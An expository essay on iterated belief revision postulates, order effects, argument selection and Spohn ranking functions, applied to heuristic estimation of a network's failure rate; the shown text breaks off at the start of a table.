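Booth and Meyer say that two sentences counteract for an agent if, on learning either one, it would reject the other. Contradictory sentences always counteract. S and X also counteract, because the agent presumes that both are false and, on learning that one is true, would still think the other false. If an agent presumes independence until shown otherwise, sentences asserting two different connections in a network will nearly always counteract.

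Suppose there are three possible connections, and the agent considers a world more plausible the fewer of them hold. It then learns one after another that all three hold. Under natural or restrained revision, it believes after each step that the latest connection holds and the other two do not. With three hundred connections, it would still believe in only the latest one. Lexicographic revision gives the right result, belief in all three, and in general it keeps every sentence the agent has learned as long as they can all be true together.

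Critics of lexicographic revision have their own examples. In Booth and Meyer's example, visitors to a wildlife park see that a distant creature is red. A local expert tells them that, since it is red, it must be a bird. The creature comes closer and is clearly not a bird. The sensible response is to doubt the expert, but lexicographic revision keeps the two most recent pieces of information, which together imply that the creature is not red. Jin and Thielscher describe a similar case. Alice's parents taught her that a person who tells lies is not good. After a date with Bob, she believes he is good, but then a reliable friend tells her that he has lied. Lexicographic revision requires her to keep believing that Bob is good and to give up what her parents taught her.

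Darwiche and Pearl gave an example that instead favors lexicographic revision over restrained revision. An agent believes that exactly one of John and Mary committed a murder, then receives persuasive evidence against John, followed by persuasive evidence against Mary. Darwiche and Pearl thought the agent should conclude that both were involved, which is the result of lexicographic revision. Under restrained revision, the agent concludes that Mary did it alone.

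In all of these examples, the agent's information is inconsistent, so some of it must be false, and the dispute is over whether to reject the older information or the newer. That dispute does not arise for S and X if both follow from the weights of one fixed network, because then both are true and the agent can keep both. Lexicographic revision therefore seems the best of the three rules for arguments that somebody has checked. If an analyst can make mistakes, the objections to it apply again, because the rule can then reject an older, correct result in favor of a newer, faulty one.

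### The Independence postulate

Natural revision also mishandles the red animal. When the agent sees the colour, "red bird" becomes the most plausible case, but red non-birds and non-red non-birds stay equally plausible. When the expert then rules out a bird, the agent no longer has any view on the colour. Natural revision satisfies C1 to C4, so Darwiche and Pearl's postulates do not settle their own example.

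Jin and Thielscher trace the fault to entrenchment. Natural revision gives a new belief the lowest possible entrenchment, so the belief comes to depend on everything the agent believed already. "The animal is red" now stands or falls with "the animal is a bird", though the two have no connection. C1 to C4 can't prevent this, because they only preserve conditional beliefs the agent already had, and here it needs a new one, "if it is not a bird, it is still red". They therefore propose the postulate of Independence:

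If ¬p ∉ Bel(Ψ ∗ q), then p ∈ Bel((Ψ ∗ p) ∗ q).

The Independence postulate requires an agent that learns p and then q to still believe p, unless learning q alone would have led it to reject p. In terms of the plausibility ordering, a p-world that was at least as plausible as a ¬p-world must become strictly more plausible than it once the agent learns p. Independence implies C3 and C4 and excludes natural revision. Booth and Meyer arrived at the same postulate separately. Among the rules that satisfy it along with C1, C2 and Booth and Meyer's stricter condition on equivalent sentences, restrained revision changes the ordering least and lexicographic revision changes it most. *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)* (Thielscher and Son, 2026) still lists Independence with C1 to C4 as the standard postulates for iterated revision.

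Independence also lets a belief grow firmer without any change in the belief set. An agent that already believes p and hears it again may have to rank p-worlds above ¬p-worlds that it had considered equally plausible, which makes p more likely to survive the next unexpected piece of evidence.

Independence does not guarantee that the agent keeps S, however. An agent with the ranked table would reject S on learning X alone, so the postulate's condition is not met. Independence reduces the 16 permitted orders to 11, and under three of those the agent still gives up S on learning X.

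Nayak and colleagues had raised a case of the same form. An agent believes that Tweety is a bird and that Tweety sings, and sees no strong link between the two. It learns that Tweety is not a bird, and later that Tweety does not sing. They held that the only reasonable conclusion is that Tweety is a non-singing non-bird. Independence does not require this conclusion, and Jin and Thielscher defend the omission on the grounds that the agent might have firmly believed from the start that if Tweety doesn't sing, Tweety is a bird. In that case, it could reasonably go back to believing that Tweety is a bird.

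That defence works for an agent with a reason to hold the conditional. In the alarm example, the corresponding conditional is "if B and C are never active together, then A and B do not coincide". The agent believes this only because it presumes that A and B do not coincide, whether or not B and C are ever active together. X is not evidence against S. The ranked table is the same whether X is evidence against S or has no bearing on it.

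### Does an ordering hold enough information?

Booth and Chandler make this into a general objection. Pam and Sam are both invited to a party far out of town, so the agent believes that neither will go. If it learned that Pam was going, it would still expect Sam to stay away, and vice versa. If it learned only that at least one was going, it couldn't say which. These facts fix the agent's plausibility ordering. The case where neither goes is most plausible, the two cases where exactly one goes are tied for second, and the case where both go is least plausible.

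Now the agent learns that Pam is going, and later that Sam is. If it believes that the two have never met, it should conclude that both are going. But if it firmly believes that they dislike each other and avoid being at the same party, it may reasonably conclude that Pam has changed her plans. The ordering of the four combinations of who goes is the same in both versions, so no rule that uses only that ordering can give both answers. In both versions, the agent concludes that both are going under lexicographic revision, and that only Sam is going under natural and restrained revision.

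Booth and Chandler infer that iterated revision does not reduce to single revisions. A complete list of how an agent would respond to each combination of Pam's and Sam's plans does not determine how it should respond to two pieces of news in a row, because the list omits whether the agent thinks one piece of news bears on the other.

Booth and Chandler offer another, less convincing pair of cases. The agent believes that the party has been cancelled, which is its only reason to think that Sam is not going. News that Pam is going would remove that reason. The agent also believes that Pam and Sam avoid each other during rough patches, but does not know whether they are in one. Booth and Chandler think that after learning that Pam is going, and then that Sam is going, the agent may suspend judgement on Pam. But after the news about Pam it has no view on Sam, so the news about Sam contradicts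 nothing it believes, and Vacuity requires it to keep believing that Pam is going. The case is therefore an objection to Vacuity, and it counts against reduction only for someone who already rejects Vacuity. The out-of-town party case does not have this problem.

A theorem also supports their conclusion. *Observations on Darwiche and Pearl's Approach for Iterated Belief Revision* (Aravanis, Peppas and Williams, 2019) describes an agent that learns ¬a, then a, and returns to its original ordering. When it learns ¬a again, it forms a different ordering from the one it formed the first time. Every step satisfies C1 to C4. If the agent's epistemic state were only an ordering, it would have to respond to ¬a the same way both times.

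*On Strengthening the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision* (Booth and Chandler, 2018) describes one way to enrich the state. Each world gets two positions on a common scale, a favourable one that applies if the new sentence is true there and a later, unfavourable one that applies if it is false. When the agent learns that Pam is going, "both go" takes its favourable position and "only Sam goes" takes its unfavourable one. If the agent thinks the two are strangers, "both go" now comes first, so it will believe that both are going when it learns that Sam is. If it thinks they are enemies, "only Sam goes" can stay ahead. Finally, the agent moves to the front the most plausible worlds in which the news is true. Lexicographic and restrained revision are special cases of this scheme.

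In the alarm example, the two positions could encode that S and X have no bearing on each other, so that the agent keeps both. But they determine only the next ordering, not the agent's next pair of positions for each world, so the gap that Darwiche and Pearl found in AGM reappears one level higher.

Lehmann, and later Sébastien Konieczny and Ramón Pino Pérez, instead made the epistemic state a list of everything the agent has learned, from which the agent works out its beliefs by a fixed method. Hans Rott criticised such proposals because the agent never changes its policy for revising, whatever it comes to believe. This is hardly a fault in a heuristic estimator, which is by definition a fixed algorithm applied to a growing collection of arguments.

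### The adder and the multiplier

C1 has met little resistance, but C2 remains controversial. Konieczny and Pino Pérez object to it with the example of an electric circuit that contains an adder and a multiplier. An agent that knows nothing about the circuit learns that both components work, then learns that the adder does not. The new information contradicts "both work", so C2 requires the agent to believe what it would have believed if it had heard only about the adder. The agent must therefore stop believing that the multiplier works, even though the news about the adder gives it no reason to.

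Jin and Thielscher reply that "both work" arrived as a single piece of information, so the agent must keep or give up all of it. If the agent had learned "the adder works" and then "the multiplier works", Independence would preserve its belief about the multiplier. They also defend C2, which requires that learning p not reorder the worlds where p is false. Everyone accepts that learning p should not reorder the worlds where p is true, so it is hard to see why it should reorder the others. Chopra and colleagues defend the recovery postulate for contraction and find that it captures the same intuition as C2.

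The reply explains why C2 behaves as it does, but it makes the agent's beliefs depend on how somebody divided up a report. One document analyzing a network may contain twenty claims. An agent that took in the document as one long conjunction and then learns that one claim is wrong loses the other nineteen. Under Independence, it could have kept them by taking in the claims one at a time.

Freund and Lehmann themselves responded to the conflict between C2 and AGM by replacing the four postulates with a different one. It requires that if two agents both reject p, they have the same beliefs after learning p, whatever else they believed before. This avoids the inconsistency but has a serious drawback, because prior beliefs then have no influence on any revision that contradicts them.

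### Relevance

In 1999 the logician Rohit Parikh proposed adding a principle about relevance to AGM. Suppose an agent's beliefs divide into two parts that have no basic sentences in common, such as beliefs about an adder and beliefs about a multiplier. If the agent learns something expressed only in the vocabulary of one part, its beliefs in the other part should not change. AGM alone doesn't guarantee this, since amnesic revision satisfies AGM and discards everything.

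The principle looks harmless, but it conflicts with Darwiche and Pearl's postulates. Peppas, Fotinopoulos and Seremetaki, in *Conflicts between Relevance-Sensitive and Iterated Belief Revision*, found the conflict in a language with three basic sentences, and Aravanis and colleagues extended it to belief sets in any finite language, provided they divide into separate parts. The proof for C2 fits the circuit well:

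1. The agent believes that the adder is broken and the multiplier works. By Parikh's axiom, if it learned now that the multiplier was broken, it would go on believing that the adder was broken.
2. Instead, it learns from a single report that both components work, and believes this.
3. It then learns that the multiplier is broken. By Parikh's axiom, this should not affect its belief about the adder, so it should believe that the adder works.
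4. But "the multiplier is broken" contradicts the report. By C2, the agent must believe what it would have believed without the report, which, by step 1, is that the adder is broken.

This happens for every epistemic state whose beliefs divide in this way. For C1, C3 and C4, Aravanis and colleagues prove that the conflict arises in at least one epistemic state for each such belief set. Independence also conflicts with the axiom, because it implies C3 and C4. Darwiche and Pearl's own example of a rule, which they built on Spohn's ranking functions, conflicts with the axiom too.

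Mukesh Dalal's operator, by contrast, satisfies Parikh's axiom and therefore breaks Darwiche and Pearl's postulates. After each revision, it ranks worlds from scratch by how many basic sentences they would change in the agent's current beliefs. Leaving R aside, it handles S and X correctly. After learning S, the agent believes S and ¬X, and the nearest world where X is true is the one where S is also true.

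Similarly, in estimation, an argument with no bearing on a quantity should leave its estimate unchanged. A proof about the multiplier should not move an estimate of the adder's error rate. Parikh's axiom has the same result in that case, but under it, relevance depends on the vocabulary of the agent's beliefs, which is the wrong test in the alarm example. The agent starts out believing ¬S, ¬X and R, which share no basic sentence. By the axiom, learning S should therefore leave R untouched, yet an agent that follows the estimate gives R up.

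The connection between S and R comes from the calculation behind the estimate, which the belief set does not record. The plausibility ordering does reflect the connection, by ranking the world with S and ¬R as more plausible than the world with S and R. The ranked alarm example therefore violates Parikh's axiom starting with the first revision.

An estimator also cannot sort arguments into relevant and irrelevant by their subject, because S has no effect on the estimated alarm rate once X is present.

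## Should the order in which arguments arrive matter?

If S comes first, the estimated alarm rate rises from 0.1% to 1%, then drops to 0 when X arrives. If X comes first, the estimate drops to 0 at once and stays there. Both orders end at the same number because the estimator uses all its arguments together. An agent that revises its beliefs takes in one sentence at a time and starts each revision from the result of the last, so its final beliefs may depend on the order.

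### Why the last of two conflicting inputs wins

Two AGM postulates imply that order matters when inputs conflict. Let p and q be sentences that could each be true but can't both be true, such as S and ¬S.

1. An agent learns p and then q. By Success, it now believes q.
2. Since q could be true, Consistency requires the agent's beliefs to be consistent. It therefore does not believe p.
3. If the agent learns q and then p, the same steps show that it believes p and does not believe q.

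The two final belief sets differ regardless of the agent's initial beliefs and how it reorders the worlds between revisions. No further postulate for iterated revision can change this unless Success or Consistency is dropped.

When inputs are compatible, AGM sometimes guarantees the opposite. Friedman and Halpern, in *Belief Revision*, point out that although the postulates describe single revisions, they have consequences for sequences. If q is compatible with what the agent believes after learning p, Inclusion and Vacuity make the second revision a plain expansion, and postulates 7 and 8 then give

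(K ∗ p) ∗ q = (K ∗ p) + q = K ∗ (p ∧ q).

If p is also compatible with what the agent believes after learning q, learning q and then p also leads to K ∗ (p ∧ q). S and X can both be true, so the proof above does not apply to them. But an agent with the ranked table rejects each on learning the other, so AGM doesn't guarantee the same result in both orders.

### X first, then S

In the last section, the agent with the ranked table learned S and then X. Natural and restrained revision ended with ¬S, X and R, and lexicographic revision with S, X and R. This is what happens when X comes first:

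| Place after learning X | Natural | Restrained | Lexicographic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ¬S, X, R | ¬S, X, R | ¬S, X, R |
| 2 | ¬S, ¬X, R | ¬S, ¬X, R | S, X, R |
| 3 | S, ¬X, ¬R | S, ¬X, ¬R | ¬S, ¬X, R |
| 4 | S, ¬X, R | S, ¬X, R | S, ¬X, ¬R |
| 5 | S, X, R, level with ¬S, ¬X, ¬R | S, X, R | S, ¬X, R |
| 6 | | ¬S, ¬X, ¬R | ¬S, ¬X, ¬R |
| **Beliefs after then learning S** | **S, ¬X, ¬R** | **S, ¬X, ¬R** | **S, X, R** |

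Under natural and restrained revision, the agent now rejects R, which it accepted when S came first. So two analysts who read the same two reports in different orders would disagree about whether the alarm is rare. The analyst who read about X first would be wrong, since the alarm never fires.

Natural and restrained revision agree here because they differ only over ties, and no tie affects which S-world comes first in this table. Under both rules, the agent gives X top priority when it arrives and stops believing it at the next step. Booth and Meyer cite Rott's term "temporal incoherence" for ranking the newest information highest but not ranking fairly new information above old.

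Under lexicographic revision, an agent ends up accepting S, X and R whether it learns S or X first, and accepting R agrees with the estimate of 0. But the two orders produce different plausibility orderings. If a reviewer then shows that the two analyses can't both be right, each agent keeps the one it learned last and gives up the other. The agent that learned X last still accepts R, while the agent that learned S last rejects it.

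### Recency and reliability

Jin and Thielscher list two basic assumptions behind AGM: new evidence describes a world that does not change, and it is more reliable than the agent's earlier beliefs. Delgrande, Dubois and Lang (2006), in *Iterated revision as prioritized merging*, argue that these are hard to reconcile once there is more than one piece of evidence. A later report may be more up to date if the world is changing, but there is no reason to expect it to be more accurate if the world is static. Their example is someone who comes home to three answering machine messages from different friends about a party they all attended. Nobody would believe the third friend over the first because of the order of the messages. Historians often give more weight to older reports of an ancient event, because the writers lived closer in time to it.

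Delgrande and colleagues propose to rank pieces of information by reliability and merge them. If they are all consistent, the agent accepts them all. If they are not, more reliable information takes precedence, and information of equal reliability counts equally. When two equally reliable analyses reach opposite conclusions about S, the agent suspends judgement on S, whichever it read first. Ordinary iterated revision is the special case in which each input is treated as more reliable than all earlier ones.

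Their conditions for merging imply C1, C3, C4 and Independence, but not C2. If every input has its own reliability level, only one method satisfies both their conditions and C2. The agent starts with the most reliable input and works down, adding each input that is consistent with what it has accepted so far and rejecting the others entirely. Lexicographic revision does the same with whatever the agent has learned, treating more recent inputs as more reliable.

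A trained network with fixed weights is a static world, so Delgrande and colleagues' argument applies to it directly. Ranking analyses by reliability also handles mistakes better than ranking them by recency, because a careful old analysis can outrank a careless new one. Ranking by reliability does not help when the arguments are all correct but support different estimates, which is the normal case for an estimator.

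### A set has no order

Christiano and colleagues require the opposite of what the proof above establishes for revision. A heuristic estimator must return the same estimate for any two lists of arguments that differ only in order or repetition. An algorithm can easily meet this requirement. In one they describe, each argument is a list of pairs of quantities inside a circuit, and the algorithm tracks how the two members of each pair vary together. It treats any pair that no argument mentions as unrelated. Given several arguments, it combines their lists into one and runs once, so neither the order of the arguments nor the repetition of a pair changes the estimate.

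In belief revision, by contrast, hearing a sentence again can make the agent hold it more firmly, which may change what it gives up later. That is reasonable if the repetition comes from a second witness, but rereading the same derivation gives no such support. A second, independent derivation of S does add support, because it makes an undetected mistake less likely to matter, but it is a different argument and is added to the set separately.

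### Restating everything each time

There is a way of feeding arguments to an agent that removes the conflict between the two theories, at least while nothing goes wrong. Let each new input restate all the earlier ones. The agent learns S, and then learns "S and X" instead of X alone. Since "S and X" implies S, C1 applies and makes the earlier input redundant:

Bel((Ψ ∗ S) ∗ (S ∧ X)) = Bel(Ψ ∗ (S ∧ X)).

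If X comes first and "S and X" second, C1 gives the same right-hand side. In the ranked table, S and X are both true in only one world, and R is true there, so all three rules now lead to belief in S, X and R whichever input comes first. The argument extends to any number of inputs. If the agent learns a, then a ∧ b, then a ∧ b ∧ c, the last input implies both earlier ones, so applying C1 twice removes them.

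The agent then doesn't need the successive states, since it could just as well start from its original ordering each time and revise by everything it has learned so far. Delgrande and colleagues describe this as one of three quite different things people mean by revision, and trace it to Gärdenfors and Makinson. On this reading, the plausibility ordering is background knowledge, and new observations change the conclusions the agent draws from it but not the ordering itself. This reading is also a fair description of a heuristic estimator.

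The problem returns when somebody refutes an argument. Suppose the agent learned X, then "S and X", and now learns that X is false. Because ¬X contradicts both earlier inputs, applying C2 twice gives the beliefs the agent would have had if it had learned only ¬X, namely ¬S, ¬X and R. The agent gives up S, although nobody questioned it. If it had learned S first and then "S and X", it would have kept S and rejected R. *Parallel Belief Revision via Order Aggregation* (2025) uses the adder and the multiplier to question whether a single conjunction is the right way to represent several things that an agent learns together.

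The remedy is to restate again. Suppose the agent learns "S and not X", which lists everything that now stands. C2, the most disputed of Darwiche and Pearl's postulates, cancels every earlier input that included X, and C1 makes an earlier input of S alone redundant, so the agent believes S and ¬X and rejects R in both orders. But this works only when X turns out to be false. If an analyst withdraws the argument for X, only S still stands. The agent already believes S, so revising by it leaves X in place, and the agent has to contract instead. Contraction can make the order matter again. *Parallel Belief Contraction via Order Aggregation* (2025) notes that giving up several sentences one after another can lead to different results in different orders, with no principled way to prefer one order. An estimator deletes the withdrawn arguments from its set and runs again.

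### Merging two arguments that disagree

Avoiding order dependence is easy if one ignores arguments, but difficult if every argument must count. Christiano and colleagues work through a case in which two sound arguments give different numbers for the same quantity.

The problem starts with n points and a weighted one-way edge from each point to every other. A Hamiltonian cycle is a round trip that visits every point exactly once, and its weight is the product of its edge weights. The task is to find the total weight of all (n − 1)! such cycles. This is extremely hard even to approximate for large n, but an invented example with three points has only two cycles, so we can check every estimate against the exact total.

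| Weight of the edge | to 1 | to 2 | to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **from 1** | – | 4 | 8 |
| **from 2** | 1 | – | 2 |
| **from 3** | 1 | 1 | – |

The cycle 1→2→3→1 has weight 4 × 2 × 1 = 8, and 1→3→2→1 has weight 8 × 1 × 1 = 8, so the true total is 16.

With no arguments, the estimator presumes that the weight of a set of edges is unrelated to whether they form a cycle. The average edge weight is 17/6, so the estimate is 2 × (17/6)<sup>3</sup>, or about 45.5.

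Every cycle leaves each point exactly once. The average weights of the edges leaving the three points are 6, 1.5 and 1, which gives 2 × 6 × 1.5 × 1 = 18.

Every cycle also enters each point exactly once. The averages for the edges entering the three points are 1, 2.5 and 5, which gives 25.

An estimator that let the latest argument override the earlier one would answer 25 or 18 depending on the order. Christiano and colleagues apply the presumption of independence once more. They imagine drawing n edges at random, with heavier edges more likely, and ask how likely the draw is to leave each point exactly once and how likely it is to enter each point exactly once. They then presume that these two events are independent. In effect, each argument becomes a correction factor on the first estimate, and the factors multiply:

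combined estimate = (outgoing estimate × incoming estimate) / first estimate = 18 × 25 / 45.5 ≈ 9.9.

Multiplication gives the same result in either order, and both arguments affect the answer. (This version needs positive weights. With mixed signs, they estimate the positive and negative cycles separately and subtract, which can go badly wrong when the two totals nearly cancel.)

In this example, however, 9.9 is further from 16 than the estimate of 18 from outgoing edges alone. Christiano and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale. The combined estimate beat both of the estimates it combined for many kinds of graph, but where a few edges had most of the weight, it did much worse than even the first estimate. They took this as a sign that they had overlooked an argument, and they found it. A draw may pick the same edge twice, and then it can neither leave every point once nor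 enter every point once. The two events therefore tend to fail together, and the combined estimate had counted this shared cause twice. The fix is to presume independence only among draws without repeats, which means dividing by the probability that a draw has no repeats.

In the three-point example that probability is about 34%, compared with 56% if all six edges had equal weight. The first estimate is exact for equal weights, so only the difference needs correcting. Multiplying the estimate by 56/34 gives about 16.4, close to the true value of 16.

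The third argument describes how the other two are related, and has no effect until both are present. It does not rank outgoing edges above incoming ones, or the reverse. A plausibility ordering could imitate its effect for a single question by ranking enough combinations, but somebody would have to do the calculation first. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the example worked out conveniently. They write that if there were sound arguments that nobody could see a plausible way to merge, it would be a serious obstacle to the whole idea of a heuristic estimator.

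### Chosen arguments

Ignoring the order of arguments does not protect an estimator from someone who chooses which ones to supply. The first section described a sum of three unknown numbers, each +1 or −1, where a valid proof that one of them is +1 happened to move the estimate away from the truth. Suppose instead that there are a thousand such numbers, with random signs, and an advocate wants the estimate to be high. The sum typically lies within a few dozen of zero, but the advocate can push the estimate to about 500 by proving the value of every +1 and mentioning no −1. All the proofs are valid, and their order does not affect the estimate.

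With a thousand numbers, the estimate becomes correct once someone has supplied them all. Christiano and colleagues show that with infinitely many, it may never settle. One of their examples is the sum of ±1/x<sup>2/3</sup> for x = 1, 2, 3 and so on, with signs that follow no visible pattern. The squares of the terms add up to about 3.6, so if the signs are treated as random, the sum has a standard deviation of about 1.9 and is almost certainly finite. But the positive terms alone add up to infinity, and the negative terms to minus infinity. However many terms the estimator has already seen, an advocate can present enough of the remaining positive ones to push the estimate as high as they like, and an opponent can then use negative ones to push it as low as they like.

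Knowing that the quantity is bounded doesn't help. Suppose totals above 1 count as 1 and totals below −1 count as −1. An advocate first presents terms that add up to less than −100. The remaining terms are very unlikely to make up the difference, so the estimate is close to −1. Another advocate then presents positive terms until the sum passes +100, and the estimate rises to nearly +1. They can continue like this forever, whatever the true value is.

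A debate in which one side argues for a high number and the other for a low one does not always fix this. Christiano and colleagues give a counterexample. It uses the same sum, but each term's numerator is 2 with probability 1/3 and −1 with probability 2/3. The average is still zero, and the sum is still almost certainly finite, with a standard deviation of about 2.7. The debaters take turns, each revealing one term per turn. The high side looks for 2s, which occur at about every third place, so its k-th term adds about 0.96/k<sup>2/3</sup>. The low side looks for −1s, which are twice as common, so it finds its k-th term earlier, where the terms are larger, but it still subtracts only about 0.76/k<sup>2/3</sup>. The high side gains a little in every round, and these gains add up to infinity. After a million rounds the estimate is about 59, more than twenty standard deviations from zero, although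 both sides have presented their best arguments and all of them are correct.

### Order, selection and stopping

The estimate of 59 comes from which terms the debaters chose to reveal, not from the order of the turns. An estimator given the same two million terms in any other order would also return 59. A list of arguments comes from a search, and the searcher decides what to look for, what to pass on and when to stop.

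In the alarm example, the effect of stopping can easily be mistaken for an effect of order. An analyst who stops as soon as the estimate exceeds 0.5% reports 1% if S arrives first and 0 if X does. The estimator treats both sets of arguments correctly, and the reports differ because the sets differ. An analyst who stops as soon as the estimate is below 0.5% stops before looking at any arguments, because the estimate with no arguments is already 0.1%.

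Facts about the search for arguments are evidence. Christiano and colleagues note that if someone chose an argument because it raises the estimate as much as possible, one should also take into account that no stronger argument turned up. Suppose an advocate spends a month trying to show that the alarm fires often, and returns with only S. An estimator given S outputs 1%. A reader who knows about the month-long search has some reason to doubt that any undiscovered connection pushes the rate far above 1%, and good reason to suspect that the advocate withheld connections like X that lower it. An estimator that assumes nothing about where its arguments came from can't take the search into account. Its output is a reasonable belief given the arguments only if nobody picked them to mislead.

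Belief revision can take such facts into account. Friedman and Halpern suggest that an agent with an unreliable sensor should treat the reading as its observation and infer the state of the world from it. In the case of analyses, the agent learns "the first analyst reported S after a month's search" instead of S. Two such reports never contradict each other, even if one analyst reports S and the other ¬S, so the proof at the start of this section no longer applies. The agent can satisfy Success and still reach the same beliefs whatever order the reports arrive in. If the agent is certain of its observations, as Friedman and Halpern assume in this approach, learning them resembles conditioning a probability, which gives the same result in either order. (Updating by Jeffrey's rule, which handles evidence that only shifts a probability, can depend on order.) However, the agent needs prior beliefs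 about how analysts search, what they want and how often they are wrong.

How much this matters depends on the quantity. Christiano and colleagues believe that only badly behaved quantities, such as their infinite sums, allow this kind of manipulation. Their goal is an estimator that resists it. For instance, once the estimator has a good argument for the density of twin primes, its estimate should stay close to the right figure whatever other arguments an adversary adds. They write that this goal would be impossible if selective arguments could cause similar trouble for arbitrary quantities.

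A network's failure rate is an average over a finite number of inputs, which rules out the infinite versions of the problem. Hand-picked inputs can do little to mislead the estimator, since with 100-bit inputs each one moves the average by at most 2<sup>−100</sup>. Correlations between units are a likelier way to mislead it, because there are many pairs of units and a real correlation in any pair may raise or lower the estimated failure rate. If a developer reports only the correlations that lower it, the estimate can end up far too low even though each claim passes every check. A reviewer would have to know which pairs the developer examined and left out to notice this.

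## Do ranks and probabilities update better than sets of beliefs?

Most arguments change an estimate without reversing a yes-or-no belief. For example, Christiano and colleagues' treatment of Fermat's last theorem for fourth powers has five successive estimates, given in the first section, that all correspond to the same yes-or-no belief.

### Five estimates, one verdict

Suppose a<sup>4</sup> + b<sup>4</sup> = c<sup>4</sup> has a solution with a at least as large as b. The sum is then above a<sup>4</sup> and at most 2a<sup>4</sup>, a range of a<sup>4</sup> whole numbers. Exactly a of these have the form a<sup>4</sup> + b<sup>4</sup>, one for each b from 1 to a, and about 0.19a are fourth powers. If the two groups are unrelated, they are expected to share a × 0.19a / a<sup>4</sup>, or 0.19/a<sup>2</sup>, members. For small a, we have to count the fourth powers exactly. The range contains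 none when a is below 6 and one when a is 6, which gives a chance of 1/216, or about 0.5%, at a = 6. Combining all values of a gives 2.8%.

| Argument added | Effect | Chance of a solution | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 2.8% | Probably none |
| For a = 6 the only candidate is 7<sup>4</sup>, and 7<sup>4</sup> − 6<sup>4</sup> = 1,105 is not a fourth power | Removes the 0.5% for a = 6 | 2.3% | Probably none |
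| A solution with a common factor would come from a smaller solution | × 0.61 | 1.4% | Probably none |
| Both groups are denser at the lower end of the range | × 1.18 | 1.7% | Probably none |
| Fourth powers leave a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 5 | × 4/3 | 2.2% | Probably none |

In one sixth of the remaining cases, a is a multiple of 5, so numbers in both groups leave a remainder of 1 and a match is four times as likely. In the other five sixths, a match is only 4/5 as likely. On average, the last step makes a match 4/3 times as likely.

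An agent that stores only the belief "there is no solution" has the same belief in every row, even though the fair price of a bet on a solution rises by more than half between the third row and the last. Checking more small cases lowers the price again, and Christiano and colleagues write that after a modest number of checks the chance that no solution exists reaches 99.99%. Anyone relying on the belief would want to know whether the risk of error is 1 in 45 or 1 in 10,000. A plausibility ordering doesn't help much, because it can rank "a solution exists" as less plausible than "none exists" but doesn't measure the difference.

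### Why conditioning cannot leave probability 1

In Bayesian conditioning, an agent that learns E gives H the new probability

P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E).

The second row of the table is ordinary conditioning. The agent learns that a = 6 gives no solution, so the new probability is (2.80% − 0.46%) / (1 − 0.46%), or 2.3%. The later rows replace a presumption of independence that was used to calculate the probabilities, whereas conditioning keeps the original probabilities and rules out some of the possibilities.

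This difference matters most at the extremes. If H has probability 1, then "H and E" has the same probability as E, so P(H | E) is 1 for every E with a positive probability. Shenoy's *On Spohn's Rule for Revision of Beliefs* (1991) calls a probability of 1 "incorrigible" and points out that ordinary beliefs can be given up. Someone who believes that it is snowing can look out of the window and stop believing it.

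The equation for cubes, a<sup>3</sup> + b<sup>3</sup> = c<sup>3</sup>, runs into this limit. The same calculation gives about 0.26/a expected solutions for each a, and these add up to infinity, though very slowly. Christiano and colleagues expect about one solution with a and b up to 100, two up to 10,000 and three up to a million. If each value of a has an independent chance of giving a solution, a solution exists with probability 1. A search up to a million finds none, which had a probability of about 5%. That is a little suspicious, but conditioning on it leaves the probability at 1, because the expected number of solutions beyond a million is still infinite. The same is true of a search up to any other number.

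The estimate fell from 1 to 0 because of the discovery that large solutions come only from smaller ones, so the values of a do not give independent chances of a solution. The estimator can make this jump because it recalculates the probability on a corrected assumption.

AGM handles the reversal. If an agent believes a solution exists and then learns that none does, the Success postulate makes it accept the news and the Consistency postulate keeps its beliefs consistent. It doesn't matter how firmly it held the old belief, unless that belief was a logical truth.

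A Bayesian can reply that nobody should have assigned a probability of 1. Suppose the agent had allowed a 1% chance that some unnoticed relation rules out all solutions. The search up to a million was certain to fail if there was such a relation and 5% likely to fail otherwise, so its failure would have raised the 1% to about 17%. A later proof could then raise it to 100%. This seems the right attitude for a person to take, but somebody has to choose the 1%, and a similar figure for every presumption that goes into an estimate.

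### Learning something that had probability zero

Another repair keeps the probability of 1 but defines how to update when the agent learns something to which it had given probability 0, a case where the usual formula divides by zero. Popper measures, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, avoid the division by treating conditional probability as basic.

One can picture such a measure as a stack of ordinary probability distributions. The agent normally uses the top one. If it learns something that the top distribution gives probability 0, it moves down to the first distribution that gives that evidence a positive probability and conditions there. For the cubes, the top distribution could give a solution probability 1 and the next could give it probability 0. The stack is a plausibility ordering with a probability distribution at each level. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,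 David Makinson and others have used ideas from belief revision to build probabilities of this kind.

The stack determines what the agent thinks after one surprise, but not what the new stack should be. An agent that throws away everything incompatible with E cannot revise its beliefs properly if E later turns out to be false. So the gap that Darwiche and Pearl found in AGM exists for probabilities too. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn made this point in *Ordinal Conditional Functions* (1988) and proposed a theory that closes the gap.

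### Ranking functions

Spohn started from orderings of worlds and considered, but rejected, the two rules now known as lexicographic and natural revision. Lexicographic revision accepts every piece of news as firmly as possible, and natural revision accepts it as weakly as possible. An agent that follows either rule can't always get back to its earlier ordering, and its final ordering depends on the order of the news even when the news merely accumulates. Spohn concluded that an input must also specify how firmly the agent accepts the news, and that the distances between worlds matter as well as their order.

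A ranking function κ assigns each possible world a whole number, its degree of disbelief, with at least one world at 0. (Spohn's original version also allows infinite ranks.) The rank of a sentence is the lowest rank of any world in which it is true. The agent believes p if κ(¬p) is above 0, and that number is the firmness of the belief. If κ(p) and κ(¬p) are both 0, the agent has no view on p. The rank of q given p is

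κ(q | p) = κ(p ∧ q) − κ(p).

To accept p with firmness n, the agent shifts the ranks of all the p-worlds by one amount, so that the best of them has rank 0, and the ranks of all the ¬p-worlds by another, so that the best of them has rank n. Distances within each group stay the same, so Darwiche and Pearl's conditions C1 and C2 hold. C3 and C4 also hold if the agent accepts p at least as firmly as it did before. If it accepts p more firmly, every p-world becomes more plausible relative to every ¬p-world, and the Independence postulate holds as well.

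The same rule covers losing confidence. If the agent believes p with firmness 5 and lowers that to 2, it still believes p, but less firmly. If it lowers the firmness to 0, it suspends judgement on p, which is a contraction. Because the rule preserves the distances, the agent can undo any such change by restoring the old firmness.

### The alarm with ranks

The ranks in the alarm example only represented an order. We can instead treat them as Spohn's numbers and assume that the agent accepts S (units A and B coincide) and X (B and C are never active together), each with firmness 2.

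| World | At first | After S | After S, then X | After X | After X, then S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¬S, ¬X, R | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
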